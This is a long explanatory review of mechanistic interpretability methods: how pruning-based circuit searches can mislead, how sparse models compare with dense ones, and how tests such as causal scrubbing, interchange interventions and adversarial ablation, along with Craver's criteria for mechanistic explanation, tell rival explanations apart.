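Drori also looked for omissions by ablating each node of the original model separately and checking whether the circuits contained the 20 nodes whose removal hurt performance most. Every circuit scored badly. But many of the missing nodes had no recognisable meaning, and Drori suspects that they only keep activations in their normal range, as a constant would. A low score may therefore be weak evidence that a circuit omits steps of the task.

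### The same score from the wrong rule

In the simplified IOI task, the search used only prompts whose two names had opposite genders. Two rules then give the same answers:

| Prompt | Match the first name | Choose the opposite of the second name |
|---|---|---|
| when Leo was at the store, Mia urged | him | him |
| when Leo was at the store, Jose urged | him | her |

When both names have the same gender, as in the second prompt, only the first rule gives the right answer. The larger of Drori's models was correct on 89% of opposite-gender prompts and 81% of same-gender prompts, so it could not have been relying mainly on the second rule.

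Drori ran the search on this model 100 times with different random starting points and kept the 77 runs that reached a loss below 0.15. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right answer a probability close to zero on same-gender prompts because they implemented only the second rule. Other runs with the same settings produced circuits that handled both kinds of prompt.

The second rule might still play a small part in the model, which would help to explain why the model's accuracy is eight points lower on same-gender prompts. If so, the search found a real but minor contribution and missed the main one. Either way, a researcher who ran the search once and tested the circuit on more opposite-gender prompts could have reached the wrong conclusion about how the model works.

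### How removing nodes amplifies the rest

Drori traced part of the problem to layer normalisation, the rescaling step that transformers apply to the residual stream. Leaving out some details, it divides the stream by its overall size:

normalised stream = stream / overall size of the stream

Suppose a node adds 1 in the direction of the right answer, and the whole stream has size 10. After normalisation, the node contributes 0.1. If the search removes most of the other nodes and the size falls to 2, the same node contributes 0.5. It might take five such nodes to reach 0.5 in the full model, but one is enough in the circuit, so the other four look unnecessary.

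To prevent this, Drori saved the sizes from the original model and used them in the pruned one. The circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss. Their behaviour on same-gender prompts improved in the larger model but got worse in the smaller one, which Drori found surprising. All 100 runs for each model shared one set of tuned search settings, so the choice of settings could explain the difference between the models.

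Gao and colleagues also use normalisation that divides by the size of the stream, and their final rescaling of the output scores gives a small circuit another way to amplify a weak signal. Their circuits could therefore benefit from the same effect, but Drori did not test them.

### How much of this applies to the original circuits

Drori set removed nodes to zero because this nearly always gave smaller circuits than setting them to their averages. In hindsight, Drori suspects that averages would have been more faithful, but they gave circuits of about 100 nodes even for the simple task of matching a pronoun to a name. The missing attention pattern may depend on this choice. When the search sets every query and key to zero, the head attends evenly, whereas average values could leave its attention uneven. Drori's stories and tasks also differed from those of Gao and colleagues, and there were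 only three tasks.

Gao and colleagues tested parts of their accounts of the bracket counter and the string-closing circuit in the unpruned model, so these two circuits have support that Drori's lack. The figure of 16 is more open to doubt, because it averages over all 20 tasks and depends on the search. Drori blames the pruning method rather than sparse training, and suggests repeating the size comparison with a method that finds faithful circuits.

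Gao and colleagues' paper later appeared at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, in 2026. The conference version has the same abstract, which describes the circuits' validation as having "considerable rigor" and does not mention the replication.

### Fewer weights without fewer nodes

Counting edges always favours a sparse model to some extent. Keeping a neuron with 5 nonzero weights adds far fewer edges to a circuit than keeping one with 500, so a sparse model's circuit can have fewer edges than a dense model's even if both contain the same number of neurons. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) shows how much this can matter in DeiT-III, a transformer image classifier. Zhang removed weights after training instead of during it, then briefly retrained the model, which recovered some of the lost accuracy.

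For each of 100 kinds of image, Zhang searched for a circuit, a small set of nodes that reproduces the model's decision about whether an image is of that kind. The method follows Gao and colleagues', with changes that address Drori's findings. The circuit has to match the model's decisions, including its mistakes, rather than the correct labels. Each normalisation step divides by at least as much as it does in the full model, so removing nodes cannot amplify the others. Zhang also compared circuits only at equal agreement with their models, since a circuit can be smaller because it matches its model less closely.

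| Weights removed | Model's accuracy | Weights in a circuit | Nodes in a circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | – | 15.0% |
| 70% | 80.4% | about 3 times fewer | 15.8% |
| 90% | 61.5% | about 9 times fewer | 15.8% |

The circuits in the pruned models have far fewer weights than those in the original model, but slightly more nodes. They contain at least as large a share of their model's weights, so they have fewer weights only because the whole model does. Retraining the original model without pruning also slightly increased the number of nodes in its circuits, but pruning increased it further.

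Zhang's results do not refute Gao and colleagues. Zhang hypothesises that when a model is sparse during training, its computation can form around the few weights it has, whereas pruning removes weights from an existing computation. Zhang notes that nobody has tested this by training the same image model with sparse weights from the start. Drori's node counts suggest that sparse training makes a difference, but Drori's search allowed the amplification that Zhang prevented.

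Zhang's work also contains some of the best evidence that a learned mask can find parts that matter. Removing 70% of the weights without retraining lowered accuracy on photographs of American alligators from 92% to 48%. Zhang then restored only the removed weights that belonged to the original model's alligator circuit, and accuracy returned to 92%. Across all 100 image classes, restoring a circuit's own weights recovered 93% of the model's lost confidence in the right class. Restoring the same number of weights from other circuits or random nodes recovered at most 42%. Two of the problems Drori described, amplification and rewards for correcting the model, could not have improved these circuits' results.

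### One weight at a time

The announcement of Gao and colleagues' paper calls the circuits "global rather than datapoint dependent", because one circuit covers every prompt in a task. But each circuit covers only one task, and its weights may have other uses on other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a single weight has one describable use across the whole range of text a model was trained on.

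They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote up to 100 short rules, as Python functions, for when the weight matters. To test a rule, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applies:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight active only where the rule applies − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

If removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 10 units, and restoring it only where the rule applies brings the increase down to 1, recovery is 90%. They also ran the opposite test, with the weight active only where the rule does not apply. A rule passed if recovery was at least 75% on the first test and at most 25% on the second, and if the rule applied to no more than half of the text. For one weight in Gao and colleagues' model, the rule that the current word is "import" or "from" passed easily.

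Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested two sparse and two dense models, including Drori's. The table gives the share of nonzero weights with a rule that passed:

| Model | On the text used to write the rule | On new text | Reliably, over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
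| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The abstract's range for sparse models, 12% to 31%, is higher than the figures from the strictest test. The gap between sparse and dense models is still large, and it widens as the test becomes stricter. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects on the loss had a reliable rule.

This method removes one weight at a time from an otherwise intact model, which avoids the main weakness of a circuit search, where thousands of simultaneous ablations can cancel each other or amplify what remains. However, the rules describe when a weight matters, not what it computes. Most of them refer to a single word or fragment, and none depends on a state such as being inside an open string. One neuron that responds to numbers has nine nonzero input weights, several of which respond to numbers with different digit counts. This is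 more detailed than the label "number neuron", but still far from explaining what the model does with a number.

### Does a sparse model explain a dense one?

The models people use are dense, so a readable sparse model helps explain them only if the two compute in a similar way. Gao and colleagues found that the words that are hard for a sparse model to predict are largely the same ones that are hard for a dense model. The overlap is about as close as between two dense models trained from different random starting points. But models that compute differently can still make similar errors.

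To connect a sparse model more directly to an existing dense one, Gao and colleagues trained the sparse model together with a set of bridges between the two. Before every attention layer and MLP block, a bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and vice versa. Training pushes these translations to match the real activations. It also pushes hybrid runs, which start in one model and cross a bridge to finish in the other, to reproduce the dense model's output. The sparse model's activations therefore have to correspond to the dense model's at every stage, which is a stronger condition than matching its final outputs.

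They used the bridges for two experiments. In the first, the prompt contained a string opened with a double quotation mark. They chose a channel in the sparse model's circuit that signals the type of mark, computed how its value would change if the mark were single, and sent that change across the bridge. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. In the second, the prompt was code ending in "return True", which should be followed by a new line, whereas "while True" should be followed by a colon. Changing a channel that tracks the first word of the line made the dense model more likely to write a colon, though the effect was weaker.

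Both results suggest that the bridge located information the dense model uses, but they do not establish that the dense model carries out the same steps as the sparse circuit. The dense model could store the type of quotation mark in the translated direction and then use it differently from the sparse circuit's detector, classifier and attention head. Gao and colleagues chose the channels by hand and describe the results as preliminary.

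Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start from the dense weights instead. They approximate each weight matrix W as a product of two matrices that consist mostly of zeros:

W ≈ A × B

The product introduces a layer of new units between the input and the output. Each unit reads from a few inputs through A and writes to a few outputs through B, and researchers can ablate it like a neuron. Yan and colleagues replaced one matrix this way in models from GPT-2 small to Qwen3.5-27B. They found circuits with fewer edges than transcoders gave at the same loss. Exact factorisations with dense A and B needed more edges, so the saving comes from the sparsity, not the factorisation. However, that comparison counts edges, and a dense unit has many edges by construction.

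Replacing every attention and MLP matrix in GPT-2 small was harder, because the errors accumulate. Yan and colleagues compared the result with a model trained to be sparse from the start, with the same number of nonzero weights. Lower loss is better:

| Model | Text used for fitting or training | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Factorised GPT-2 small | 4.2 million tokens | 3.90 |
| The same, after further training of the nonzero weights | 20.6 million tokens | 3.44 |
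| Sparse from the start | 2.9 billion tokens | 3.45 |

The further training makes the factorised model useful but weakens its connection to the original, because it adjusts the nonzero weights to predict text without requiring A × B to stay close to W. Yan and colleagues also measure a circuit's sufficiency and necessity against the replacement model, so a good score is evidence about the replacement. Using the circuit to explain GPT-2 small requires a further argument that the two models compute their outputs through the same steps, and similar loss is not enough to show this.

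The comparison also suggests that a sparse model's circuits do not always pass the deletion test. In the model that was sparse from the start, with about 68% of its weights at zero, deleting the circuits for IOI and for documentation either had almost no effect or improved the score. Gao and colleagues reported that deleting circuits damaged performance, but their model was much sparser and their tasks were different.

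Behind all this work lies the idea that a dense model approximates a larger, sparse network, which researchers might recover by removing the clutter. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for that clutter in a one-layer transformer. They worked with virtual weights, which give the direct effect of one token or feature on another. For a token's effect on the score of a possible next token, the virtual weight combines two lists of 256 numbers:

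virtual weight = sum over all 256 positions of (embedding of the first token × output weights of the second)

The model has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens but only 256 numbers to represent each one, so the representations of unrelated tokens inevitably overlap. For the fragment "IN", the largest of these weights favours "utions" as the next token, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. This is an interference weight, caused by the overlap, and other parts of the model usually outweigh its effect. Someone who inferred the model's circuits from its largest weights would mistake it for something the model had learned.

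Turner and colleagues deleted the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect on the model's output, and the loss rose by only about 0.01. But the full description has about 331 million virtual weights and the original model has 2.9 million weights, so the remaining 30% is still far larger than the model. In a random sample, nearly half of the virtual weights lowered the loss on average.

Turner and colleagues estimate that about 2.4% of the virtual weights account for 90% of the total benefit, but 99% requires 13.6%. Even 2.4% is about 8 million weights, in a model with only one layer. They did not find a small sparse network underneath the dense one when they used tokens and transcoder features as the units, but they suspect that better units would give a sparser description, since the same model can be dense in one set of units and sparse in another.

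## Tests that separate the rival explanations

A high faithfulness score is consistent with all four rival explanations. Running the same search on an untrained network or a nonsense task can show whether the search created the subnetwork rather than found it, and unusual prompts can reveal a subnetwork that follows different steps from the full network. Other tests use the trained model and ordinary prompts, and vary what researchers compare, swap or remove.

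### Comparison with random circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual criteria for a circuit into statistical tests. Each test has a null hypothesis, which is a default assumption that researchers keep unless the data make it implausible. Three of the tests describe an ideal circuit:

| Test | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|
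| Equivalence | On a random prompt, the circuit is about as likely to outscore the model as the model is to outscore the circuit |
| Independence | The complement's score on a prompt is statistically unrelated to the full model's score |
| Minimality | Removing a given edge changes the circuit's score more than removing a useless edge usually does |

The minimality test requires an estimate of the effect of removing a useless edge. Shi and colleagues added a random path from input to output to the circuit, removed one edge of that path, and recorded the change. They repeated this thousands of times and compared the results with the effect of removing each of the circuit's own edges.

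They tested six published circuits. Two belong to tiny transformers compiled from known programs, and the other four came from researchers' analyses of trained models:

| Circuit | Model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a sequence | Compiled | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Fraction of letters that are x | Compiled | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
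| Docstring | Small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Both circuits failed the minimality test. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and about half of the greater-than circuit's without changing faithfulness much. Both also failed the independence test. The rest of the model still carries information about how well the model does on each prompt, which suggests that both circuits omit something.

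The equivalence results are harder to interpret. The test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the model and ignores by how much. It therefore fails a circuit that scores slightly below the model on every prompt, but passes one that scores far above the model on half the prompts and far below it on the other half. A circuit also passes whenever the data are too weak to reject the null hypothesis, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a bad circuit would pass the equivalence and independence tests for that reason.

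In two easier tests, Shi and colleagues compared each circuit with random circuits, which they built by joining random paths from input to output. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. The induction and docstring circuits beat random circuits containing 30% of the edges. So the choice of edges matters a lot, even for the circuits that failed all three ideal tests.

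In the second comparison, Shi and colleagues removed each circuit from the model and checked whether this did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. For all four circuits from trained models, it did more damage when the random circuits were drawn from the rest of the model. When the random circuits were drawn from the whole model, removing the docstring circuit no longer did clearly more damage.

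In this comparison, putting corrupted values on every edge in the model unexpectedly did less damage for IOI and greater-than than putting them on the circuit's edges alone. This is probably because a model with every edge corrupted computes its answer to the corrupted prompt, whereas corrupting only the circuit mixes two prompts. The effect disappeared when zeros replaced the corrupted values. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge it.

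Beating random circuits rules out a lucky choice of parts, but none of the four rival explanations depends on luck.

### Swapping values that should be equivalent

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a way to test what the parts of a circuit compute. Researchers draw a small graph of the proposed steps and match each step to a part of the model. If the proposal is right, any two inputs that give a step the same value should be interchangeable at the matching part.

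Suppose a model reads three numbers and reports whether either of the first two is above 3. The current input is (5, 6, 7), and the proposal assigns these roles:

| Part of the model | Proposed role | Inputs that may supply its value |
|---|---|---|
| A | Checks whether the first number is above 3 | Any whose first number is above 3, such as (8, 0, 4) |
| B | Checks whether the second number is above 3 | Any whose second number is above 3 |
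| C | None | Any at all |

Causal scrubbing starts at the output, works backwards, and makes all the permitted swaps at once, choosing the replacement inputs at random. The score is the share of the model's performance that remains. A more detailed proposal usually permits more swaps, so the test is harder.

Redwood Research applied the method to a small transformer that classifies strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. They proposed that three attention heads supply the answer. In their account, two heads check that the string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and starts with an opening one, and the third checks the nesting. The model kept 88% of its performance when they also described how the first two heads get their information, 84% when they described this for the third head instead, and 72% when they described both. The proposal was therefore close but wrong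 in some details.

In a two-layer language model, the standard account of how induction heads find and copy a repeated pattern recovered only 35% of the performance. Redwood Research raised this to 86% by revising the account, for example by letting the heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one. Switching the heads off would have shown that they matter, but not how incomplete the standard account was.

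Causal scrubbing can also distinguish mechanisms that always give the same output. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* tests it on a program that adds four digits in a fixed order. All 24 possible orders give the same total, so comparing outputs cannot identify the one the program uses. Scrubbing gave an error of zero for the correct order, and the error grew as more of the proposed steps were wrong.

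One objection is that the test is too strict because it only allows swaps between inputs that give a step exactly the same value. Researchers accept proposed explanations that lose some performance, and Redwood Research acknowledges that this is inconsistent with requiring exact matches. In a later review, one of the method's developers wrote that few researchers had adopted it, partly because "it makes your explanations look bad". The developer thinks the explanations look bad because they are poor, and doubts that anyone has produced a very faithful one for a non-toy model. Another researcher replied that some explanations of toy models had held up well, including one for modular arithmetic.

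The test can also be too lenient, because errors on different inputs can cancel. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* gives an example in which the right answer is the XOR of two bits, but the model always returns the first bit. The proposal under test is that it returns the second. Scrubbing then replaces the first bit at random and keeps the second:

| Input | Right answer | Model's answer | Model's error | Average error after swaps |
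|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average | | | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The proposal is false, but it recovers 100% of the model's performance. This model is no better than guessing, so errors can easily cancel. This can also happen in a model that does better than guessing. For example, one model added up a list but always answered 2 too high, and a proposal that wrongly ignored one of the numbers also recovered 100% of the model's performance.

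Comparing the errors input by input would expose both cases. But a model's output usually contains some noise unrelated to the behaviour under study, and an input-by-input comparison penalises a proposal for failing to reproduce that noise.

Vague proposals also pass easily. If a researcher proposes that every part matters, along with all the information in it, causal scrubbing allows no swaps and the score is 100%. A proposal that treats a group of parts as one step, "compare x and y", passes even if those parts compare 1/x with 1/y. Causal scrubbing can therefore rule out different steps only at the level of detail in the proposal. Redwood Research point out that it can also miss parts that work against the behaviour if the proposal leaves them out, such as the IOI heads that lower the correct name's score.

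### Changing an intermediate value

Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should leave the answer unchanged. An interchange intervention can also insert a value that should change the answer, so researchers can check whether it changes as predicted.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks one part, N, holds the sum of the first two. On the input (1, 2, 3) the network answers 6. The researcher runs it on (4, 5, 9), records N's value, and puts that value into N during the run on (1, 2, 3). If N holds the sum of the first two numbers, the new answer should be 9 + 3 = 12. If N holds the sum of the last two, the answer will be 1 + 14 = 15. Both versions of the network give correct sums without the intervention, so the researcher needs it to tell them apart.

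The theory behind this is called causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a step in the algorithm always has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes early uses of it on models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The proposed steps dealt with negation and relations between word meanings.

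An interchange intervention keeps the rest of the network running, so it directly tests whether a part does the same work in the full model as it does alone. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran this kind of test when they swapped internal states between prompts. A computation that exists only when most of the model is off would pass only by coincidence.

A failed test is less informative. Stanford AI Lab point out that researchers have to choose which matches between the algorithm's steps and the network's parts to test, and may miss real structure if they choose the wrong ones. For example, a network might follow the proposed algorithm but store the intermediate sum outside the part being tested.

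A pass also does not show that an explanation is unique. Méloux and colleagues found many ways to match steps to parts of one tiny network, all of which passed. If the rule for matching steps to parts is very flexible, even a random network can pass. Changing one part at a time can also mislead. If a network has five copies of a computation and outputs the majority answer, changing a single copy never changes the output, so researchers have to change several together to learn what the copies compute.

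### Removing only some of the complement

The usual test of a circuit removes its entire complement at once. In the earlier toy model with six components, the pair a and c matched the full margin of 3.0 because the other four add up to zero. Leaving some of those four in place gives different results:

| Other components left on | Margin |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0 |
| All four | 3.0 |
| b, e and f | 4.8 |
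| d alone | 1.2 |

If b, d, e and f did not matter, the margin would be about 3.0 in every row. The pair a and c fails a test that requires the margin to stay within 0.5 of 3.0 whichever combination of parts outside the circuit is removed. The smallest circuit that passes is a, b, c and d, which also reproduces the model's mistake when d is −5.0.

This stricter requirement comes from parameter decomposition, which splits a model's weights into simpler pieces. According to *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), the pieces should add up to the original weights and be as simple as possible, and as few as possible should matter on any given input. That method tests unneeded pieces by turning them down by random amounts. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* adds an adversary, an optimisation procedure that searches for the amounts that do the most damage.

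The researchers applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. On the prompt "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". They looked for pieces that explain this prediction, first requiring them to work only when all the others were off, and then requiring them to withstand random and adversarial removal as well:

| Requirement during the search | Pieces kept | Probability of "her", others off | Others turned down at random | Others set by the adversary |
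|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work with all others off | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Withstand random and adversarial removal | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six pieces fall into two groups with clear roles. One carries to the next word the information that a princess is female, and the other detects the verb "lost" and raises the score of pronouns. Together the six pieces are enough to produce "her", but they do not suppress other routes in the model that favour different words. Even the set of 150 pieces is incomplete, because the adversary can still lower the probability of "her" below the model's own 0.586.

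Random removal was too weak to reveal the problem here. It made the six pieces look even better than before, and a search that required only robustness to random removal kept 14 pieces, which also failed against the adversary. When thousands of pieces push the output in different directions, most random selections have effects that largely cancel, so random sampling rarely finds the damaging combinations.

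A second example shows that the usual test can miss a part that the full model needs. On the prompt "< u , v >", the model predicted the closing bracket with a probability of 0.547. Removing what the attention in one early layer writes at "v" lowered this to 0.015. The researchers then removed the same pieces from the 158-piece circuit they had found for this prompt. In the usual test, with everything outside the circuit off, the probability stayed at about 1.000, so the early attention seemed not to matter. When the adversary controlled the other pieces, the probability fell to 0.021.

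The announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* says that these findings cast some doubt on the subnetworks that most other methods find. The evidence for such a broad claim is limited, because it comes from a few prompts in one small model and concerns pieces of weight matrices rather than heads or edges. But the same failure can occur with any kind of component if the removed parts cancel out, and GPT-2 small has heads that push against the right answer in the IOI task.

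The pieces are also imperfect. With only the pieces that the method marked as important on each input, the model predicted text about as well as it had after 12% of its training.

Adversarial removal cannot find every part that a circuit omits. In the imaginary model with two identical circuits, either circuit passes the test even though it omits its backup, because the answer stays right whatever the adversary does to the other circuit. The method is better at finding omitted parts that interfere with the circuit than at finding spare copies.

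### Why the adversary needs limits

An unrestricted adversary can also make a good circuit fail by exploiting the noise from unused circuits. Suppose 10,000 parts are irrelevant to a prompt. Half of them add 0.01 to the margin and half subtract 0.01, so their effects cancel. Turning off a random half of them typically shifts the margin by about 0.5. An adversary can turn off all 5,000 that add to the margin and lower it by 50, even though no single part has a meaningful effect.

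To prevent this, the researchers make the adversary choose one setting for each piece and apply it to a whole batch of texts. If the noise in the example varies at random between prompts, an adversary that must use the same settings for 128 prompts can lower the margin by only about 3.5 on average. The adversary can still expose an important part that a circuit omits, because such a part usually matters in a similar way across many prompts.

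The number of optimisation steps also limits the adversary, and the result depends heavily on this number. The researchers tested the whole decomposition on 128 texts and measured how far the output moved from the original model's:

| Optimisation steps | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.83 | 1.35 | 3.84 | 25.3 | 40.2 |

They call the decomposition somewhat robust to about 20 steps and not at all robust to 160. They also think complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable, because of the noise problem. There is therefore no obvious number of steps that a circuit should have to withstand to pass. The six-piece circuit failed on the princess prompt after only four steps, so a powerful adversary was not needed to break it.

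### Models with a known mechanism

Like Miller and colleagues, Shi and colleagues used compiled transformers to check their tests. If the two compiled circuits had failed, the tests would probably have been at fault.

Because researchers know which parts of the network a planted mechanism uses, they can also measure how often a search wrongly includes a part and how often it misses one. Bayat Makou and colleagues used small transformers with two separate mechanisms for a similar purpose.

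The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025, is a common set of models and tasks for comparing methods. One track covers finding circuits, and the other covers locating the intermediate values of a proposed algorithm. Most of the circuit tasks use ordinary language models. Nobody knows the right circuit in these models, so MIB scores how faithful a method's circuits are across a range of sizes. It also includes a model trained to contain a known circuit, so researchers can compare the edges a method chooses with the correct ones.

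The main objection to comparing edges is that it assumes there is only one right circuit. In the XOR network of Hadad and colleagues, v₁ alone passes the usual tests, and so do v₂ and v₄ together. If a benchmark listed v₁ as the planted circuit, a search that returned v₂ and v₄ would score zero. Miller and colleagues showed with a compiled transformer that the right circuit can also depend on how researchers ablate the rest of the model.

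Compiled models are also much tidier than trained ones. Each part has a defined purpose, with little of the overlap and noise that make circuits in language models hard to isolate. A method can therefore succeed on a compiled model and still fail on GPT-2 small, though failure on a compiled model does show a serious problem with the method.

### Checks on circuits found by a learned search

Published circuits can serve as a rough substitute for a planted mechanism. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, trained a reinforcement learning agent to find circuits in GPT-2 small. The agent removes edges step by step and earns a reward for keeping few edges while staying faithful to the model. Because an agent may learn to exploit its reward, Khadka applied three further checks to the results:

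1. Recovery: does the circuit contain the components that earlier researchers identified for the behaviour?
2. Necessity: does the behaviour collapse when the circuit is removed from the model?
3. Specificity: does a random subgraph of the same size fail?

Khadka trained one agent on variants of three tasks and applied it to seven new tasks without further training. Earlier work had named 44 components for six of the new tasks, and the agent's circuits contained 42 of them. Removing a circuit left a faithfulness score close to zero on all seven tasks, and random subgraphs of the same size also scored zero.

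The recovery check is the most useful of the three, because the earlier researchers did not use the agent's reward. But it is easier to pass with a large circuit. The circuits had between 480 and 1,175 edges, and Chen and colleagues' IOI circuits of about 1,200 edges included around 70% of the model's nodes. A random 70% of the nodes would contain about 31 of the 44 components, so recovering 42 is better than chance but less striking than it first seems. The check also tests only which components the circuit contains, not how they are connected or what they do.

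None of the three checks shows whether the circuit is larger than necessary. Khadka also ran ACDC, which found a smaller circuit than the agent did for nine of ten behaviours. For the greater-than behaviour, ACDC needed 84 edges to reach the target faithfulness of 0.9, whereas the agent kept 464 and reached 0.98.

### Which test addresses which explanation

| Test | Rival explanation it can count against | What it can miss |
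|---|---|---|
| Same search on an untrained model or a nonsense task | The search built the circuit | A computation that the model contains but does not normally use |
| Comparison with random circuits | None of the four, only a lucky choice of parts | All four |
| Independence of the complement | The circuit omits parts | Omitted parts that work only when the circuit is present |
| Repeated searches, with transfer between the circuits | The circuit is one of many | Alternatives that the searches never return |
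| Worst-case and unfamiliar prompts | Different steps, omitted parts | Different steps that always give the same output |
| Causal scrubbing | Different steps, omitted parts | Errors that cancel, and details that the proposal leaves vague |
| Interchange interventions | Different steps, a circuit built by the search | Parts outside the proposal, and matches created by a flexible rule |
| Random or adversarial removal of the complement | A circuit that depends on one convenient deletion, omitted parts that interfere | Spare copies and equally good alternatives |
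| Planted mechanisms | Any of the four, as a weakness of the search method | Problems that arise only in larger or less tidy models |

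## When a subnetwork counts as an explanation

Two researchers can agree on the results of all these tests but disagree about whether a subnetwork explains the behaviour. One may want a description of what happens inside the intact model, while the other may accept anything that predicts the model's behaviour and shows how to change it.

### How a system could work and how it does work

The philosopher of neuroscience Carl Craver defends the first demand. In his strict version (Craver 2014), a model or diagram explains a phenomenon only if it describes the real structures that explain it.

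On this view, a model can predict accurately without explaining. Craver's *When mechanistic models explain* discusses the equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 for the action potential, the brief electrical pulse that nerve cells use to signal. The equations reproduce the pulse's shape, threshold and speed. They make the cell membrane's permeability to sodium proportional to m³h, which Hodgkin and Huxley tentatively interpreted as the probability that three particles are in place, each with probability m, and that a fourth is not in the way, with probability h. But they warned that quite different equations would probably have fitted as well, and that "the success of the equations is no evidence in favour of the mechanism". Biologists later found that sodium passes through protein channels, which they isolated and sequenced.

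Craver calls the story about particles a how-possibly model, because it describes parts that could produce the pulse without showing that they do. A how-actually model describes the parts, activities and organisation that actually produce the pulse.

Unlike the parts in the particle story, the parts of a pruned circuit certainly exist, but it is uncertain what they do and how they work together. One of Craver's criteria is that a part should not exist only under contrived laboratory conditions, and it seems reasonable to ask the same of a part's activity. Drori's pronoun circuit does not meet this standard, because its attention head spreads its attention evenly only after pruning. The circuit is therefore a how-possibly model of the way the intact network matches a pronoun to a name.

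Craver also expects an explanation to cover the conditions that prevent or alter a phenomenon. On the IOI task, GPT-2 small's confidence drops when extra sentences mention Mary, but the 26-head circuit's does not. The circuit therefore falls short of this standard, despite its good score on ordinary prompts.

### Mutual manipulability

Craver's test for whether a part belongs to a mechanism is mutual manipulability: changing the part should change the behaviour, and setting off the behaviour should change the part. Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, explain it with a roundworm that backs away when something touches its front end. The same three experiments are possible on an attention head:

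| Experiment | Neuron in the worm | Attention head in IOI |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibit the part | Disable the neuron, touch the worm, and see whether it still reverses | Ablate the head and see whether "Mary" loses its lead |
| Stimulate the part | Drive the neuron with current and see whether the worm reverses | Insert the head's value from another prompt and see whether the answer changes to match |
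| Set off the behaviour | Touch the worm and see whether the neuron fires | Run the model on IOI prompts and see whether the head responds |

The usual sufficiency test keeps the part and removes everything around it, so it is not one of them. A high faithfulness score therefore does not show that a head belongs to the mechanism in this sense.

Craver and colleagues add a matching condition, which requires the activity that researchers produce artificially to be of the same kind, and in the same range, as the activity that occurs when the behaviour runs normally. For example, brushing the worm makes the neuron fire faster but never kills it, whereas extreme stimulation can. The two experiments involve different firing rates, so researchers cannot join them into one causal chain.

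Passing the test is enough to include a part, but the test is inconclusive if the part fails only half of it. For example, ablating a backup head in the intact GPT-2 small may change little, even though the head still responds to the names in the prompt. Şerban (2026), in *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, argues that the revised test amounts to ordinary causal mediation, which means showing that an effect passes through an intermediate step. That would matter little to circuit researchers, because they are trying to establish mediation.

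### Prediction and control as the standard

On the pragmatic view, an explanation is good if it meets its users' needs. Méloux and colleagues say that a pragmatist could accept several incompatible explanations of one network, provided each helps people to predict or control it. They compare this to classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. If two explanations make the same predictions for every input and every possible intervention, no experiment could distinguish them.

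Craver defends mechanisms partly on practical grounds, arguing that someone who knows the mechanism can answer more questions about what would happen if conditions changed. The two views therefore often lead to the same experiments. They differ when an intervention controls the behaviour through a route that the model does not normally use.

### The dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe such a case. They patched a single direction, which is one weighted combination of a layer's numbers, and left the rest of the layer alone. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

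hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × first unit + 2 × second unit + 1 × third unit

The third unit carries the signal. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second is always zero. Suppose the network runs on the input 1, and a researcher patches in values from the input 5 along the direction that weights the first two units equally. The difference in the first unit then spreads across both:

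(1, 0, 1) becomes (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5

The patch to the first two units activates a dormant pathway through the second unit, which is zero on every normal run. Patching the third unit would also give 5, so the first two units seem to carry the input. The patch would fail the matching condition, because the second unit never takes the value 2 on any input.

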